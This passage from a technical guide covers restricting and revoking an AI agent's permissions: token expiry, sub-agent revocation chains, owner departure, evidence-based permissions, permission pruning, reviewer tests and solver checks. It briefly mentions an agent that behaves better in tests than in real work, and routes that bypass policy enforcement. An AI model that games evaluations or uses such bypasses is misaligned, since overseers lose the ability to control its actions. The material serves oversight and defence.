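The longer tokens may be a poor choice for an agent. Microsoft warns that a signal can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At 30 calls a minute, that delay allows 450 further calls, three times as many as a five-minute token would allow without signals. If a signal never arrived, a 28-hour token would allow up to 50,400. Changes to group membership can take a day to reach services unless an administrator also revokes the user's sessions. The retailer could combine short tokens with signals, so that if a signal is lost, the agent keeps its access for minutes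 instead of a day.

Support is also narrower for programs than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the signals cover only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to its business data, and don't work for managed identities. They take effect when an administrator disables or deletes the identity or when Microsoft rates it as high-risk. The retailer would need another way to cut off an agent that uses any other service.

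### Sub-agents and departed owners

Revoking one agent should also stop the agents working under it. *SARC* requires revocation at any layer to cut off all authority below it, but ordinary token exchange doesn't do this automatically. Suppose the support agent's token expires at 12:05. At 12:04 the payments agent exchanges it for a new five-minute token, and at 12:04:30 the retailer revokes the support agent. The payments agent can keep paying until 12:09, and another exchange just before then could add almost five minutes.

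The authorization server can prevent the extra time by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. Stopping the payments agent immediately requires each token to identify its parent, and the service to accept a token only if every token in its chain is still active. Dantuluri and Sundi built this into their broker, which refused a token whose parent they had revoked.

An agent should also lose its access when the user it acts for leaves. If a clerk leaves the company while the agent is working through that clerk's tickets overnight, the clerk no longer has any permissions. Under the intersection rule, which allows the agent to do only what both it and the user are permitted to do, the agent then has no permissions either, provided that the services look up current permissions or the tokens expire soon.

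An agent may keep working after its owner leaves, with nobody to decide whether it should. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that Entra passes sponsorship of the agent to the departing sponsor's manager. Customers can set up Microsoft workflows that email the manager and any co-sponsors. Without them, the transfer happens without notice, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, and a manager might become responsible for a dozen agents without knowing they exist.

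The retailer could give the manager 14 days to confirm that each agent is still needed, then disable any that the manager hasn't confirmed. Entra Diff (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Microsoft lets a sponsor disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can switch it back on. This division is sensible because a manager who knows little about an agent can stop it safely but shouldn't restart it.

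### Permissions that depend on evidence

An organisation may also need to reduce an agent's permissions even when nobody has left and nothing has been stolen. Suppose the retailer allowed refunds of up to $150 after testing the agent on 500 tickets, and the supplier then replaces the model. The retailer tested the old model, so its results may not hold for the new one.

Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* proposes a way to handle this. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

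Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. After the model changes, the retailer's test results are valid but no longer applicable. The system works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports, and a policy converts those claims into permissions. The permissions can grow again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a ceiling that a person has set.

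Each change in permissions gets a new version number. If an agent obtains approval for a $140 refund under version 1 and the limit falls to zero while the refund is queued, the payment service refuses the refund because the approval is out of date.

Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker, in six scenarios:

- The system refused actions that nobody had declared in advance.
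- After someone replaced the model, the agent's permissions shrank.
- The market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent had been able to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a $30,000 ceiling. It could now only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000 for a person to approve. It regained its permissions when the market returned to normal.
- With the same evidence, a cautious policy allowed no live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.
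- Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on permissions.
- The system rejected an order with an outdated approval before it reached the broker.

These results show that the software follows its rules. Shajari developed the framework, prototype and tests together, and acknowledges that this isn't independent validation. The tests didn't cover stolen credentials, forged evidence, sub-agents or permissions that depend on monitoring an agent's behaviour. They also didn't show that a real broker would reject an outdated order if permissions changed just after the last check.

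The method depends on someone noticing the change. If the supplier replaces the model without telling the retailer, the version number stays the same and the old permissions remain. An agent that behaves better in tests than in real work could be given permissions it shouldn't have. An attacker who can't gain access might instead produce alarming evidence, so that the system keeps removing permissions and the agent can't work.

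Shajari hasn't compared the method with simpler ones, such as short-lived approvals and a hand-written list of which changes affect which permissions. Such a list may be enough for an agent with four functions. For example, the retailer could write a rule that after any change of model, all refunds go to a supervisor until the agent passes the 500-ticket test again.

### Removing unused permissions

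Of the 240 actions the support agent was allowed to take, it had used 18 in 90 days. A review every quarter can gradually remove the rest:

1. List the permissions that the agent hasn't used, and ask its owner which ones it needs for rare or seasonal work.
2. Block a batch of the others with one explicit deny, starting with the most dangerous, such as permission to edit the agent's own policy. The original grants stay in place for now.
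3. Watch for refused calls and find out what caused each one.
4. If a task needs a permission, lift the deny for that permission alone, and limit it to the resources the task uses.
5. Delete the grants that nobody has missed, and then the deny.

Blocking access before deleting it makes a mistake easy to undo, because an administrator only has to edit one rule. A refused call may mean that the agent needs the permission, that its instructions lead it to make unnecessary calls, or that an attacker is testing what it can access.

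A month without refusals is weak evidence that the deleted permissions were unnecessary. If a task needs a permission once every 90 days on average, at random times, the chance that it won't need it in a given 30 days is *e*^(−30/90), or about 72%. The retailer should therefore keep a record of the permissions it deleted and name someone who can restore them quickly, even after the watching period.

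The review should also cover the range of resources each action can reach. A new tool, task or model is a reason to do the review early.

### Tests a reviewer can run

A reviewer can check the main limits in an afternoon, using test accounts and invented records.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A clerk asks the agent about a payroll file the clerk can't open | The search returns no passage from the file, and the answer doesn't reveal that it exists |
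| The reviewer copies the agent's token to another machine and uses it there | The payment service refuses the call and records it |
| The payments agent exchanges a token with a $200 limit and asks for $500 | The authorization server refuses, or issues a token that still has the $200 limit |
| The reviewer marks the agent's owner as having left | A named successor receives a notice, and the agent stops after 14 days if nobody confirms it |
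| The reviewer revokes the agent, which then repeats a call that worked before | Every service refuses within five minutes, including the courier, and so do calls from sub-agents |

Each test that access is blocked needs a matching request that should succeed. For example, if a clerk who may not read the payroll file gets no answer, a manager who may read it should make the same request. If the manager also gets no answer, the search may be broken, and the clerk's result doesn't show that the access controls work. The reviewer should check the retrieved passages as well as the answer, because the model may have received a forbidden passage and left it out of its answer.

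The result of the second test depends on which machine the reviewer runs it from. Even Dantuluri and Sundi's broker accepted a stolen token when the thief could also present the agent's workload identity, so the reviewer should repeat the test from another program on the agent's own machine.

Passing an access test shows that the system handled the tested requests correctly on that day. With 500 employees and 50,000 documents, there are 25 million combinations of reader and document. If 100 are wrong, a reviewer who tries 1,000 at random has about a 0.4% chance of finding one. It makes more sense to test the combinations where a mistake would do the most harm, such as ordinary staff opening payroll files, and to repeat the tests after every change to the index or the policies.

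### What automated policy analysis can prove

Software can check far more combinations by analysing the rules instead of sending requests. It translates the policies into a logical formula and asks a solver whether any request exists that the policies allow and the retailer wants to forbid. For the $500 limit on refunds, the question is whether there is a request *r* such that

Allow(*r*) ∧ agent(*r*) ∧ refund(*r*) ∧ amount(*r*) > 500

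If the solver proves that the policy allows no request that breaks the limit, the limit holds for every agent, order and amount, including ones nobody thought to test. If such a request exists, the solver can produce it as an example, and the retailer can see which rule is at fault. The retailer could also use a solver as Progent does, to check before each change that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused.

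The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Cedar skips a rule it can't evaluate, so the retailer's `forbid` rule does nothing if a request has no amount. The proof must either cover such requests or assume that the payment service rejects them. The solver also assumes that the data is correct. It can prove that only people on a document's ACL may read it, but not that the ACL in the index is up to date or lists the right people.

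The solver also cannot find a route that bypasses the policies. If an old back-office tool pays refunds without going through the policy enforcement point, an agent with access to that tool can pay $5,000, even though the proof about the $500 limit is still correct. To find the gap, the reviewer has to list every program that can reach the payment service and try a $501 refund through each one.
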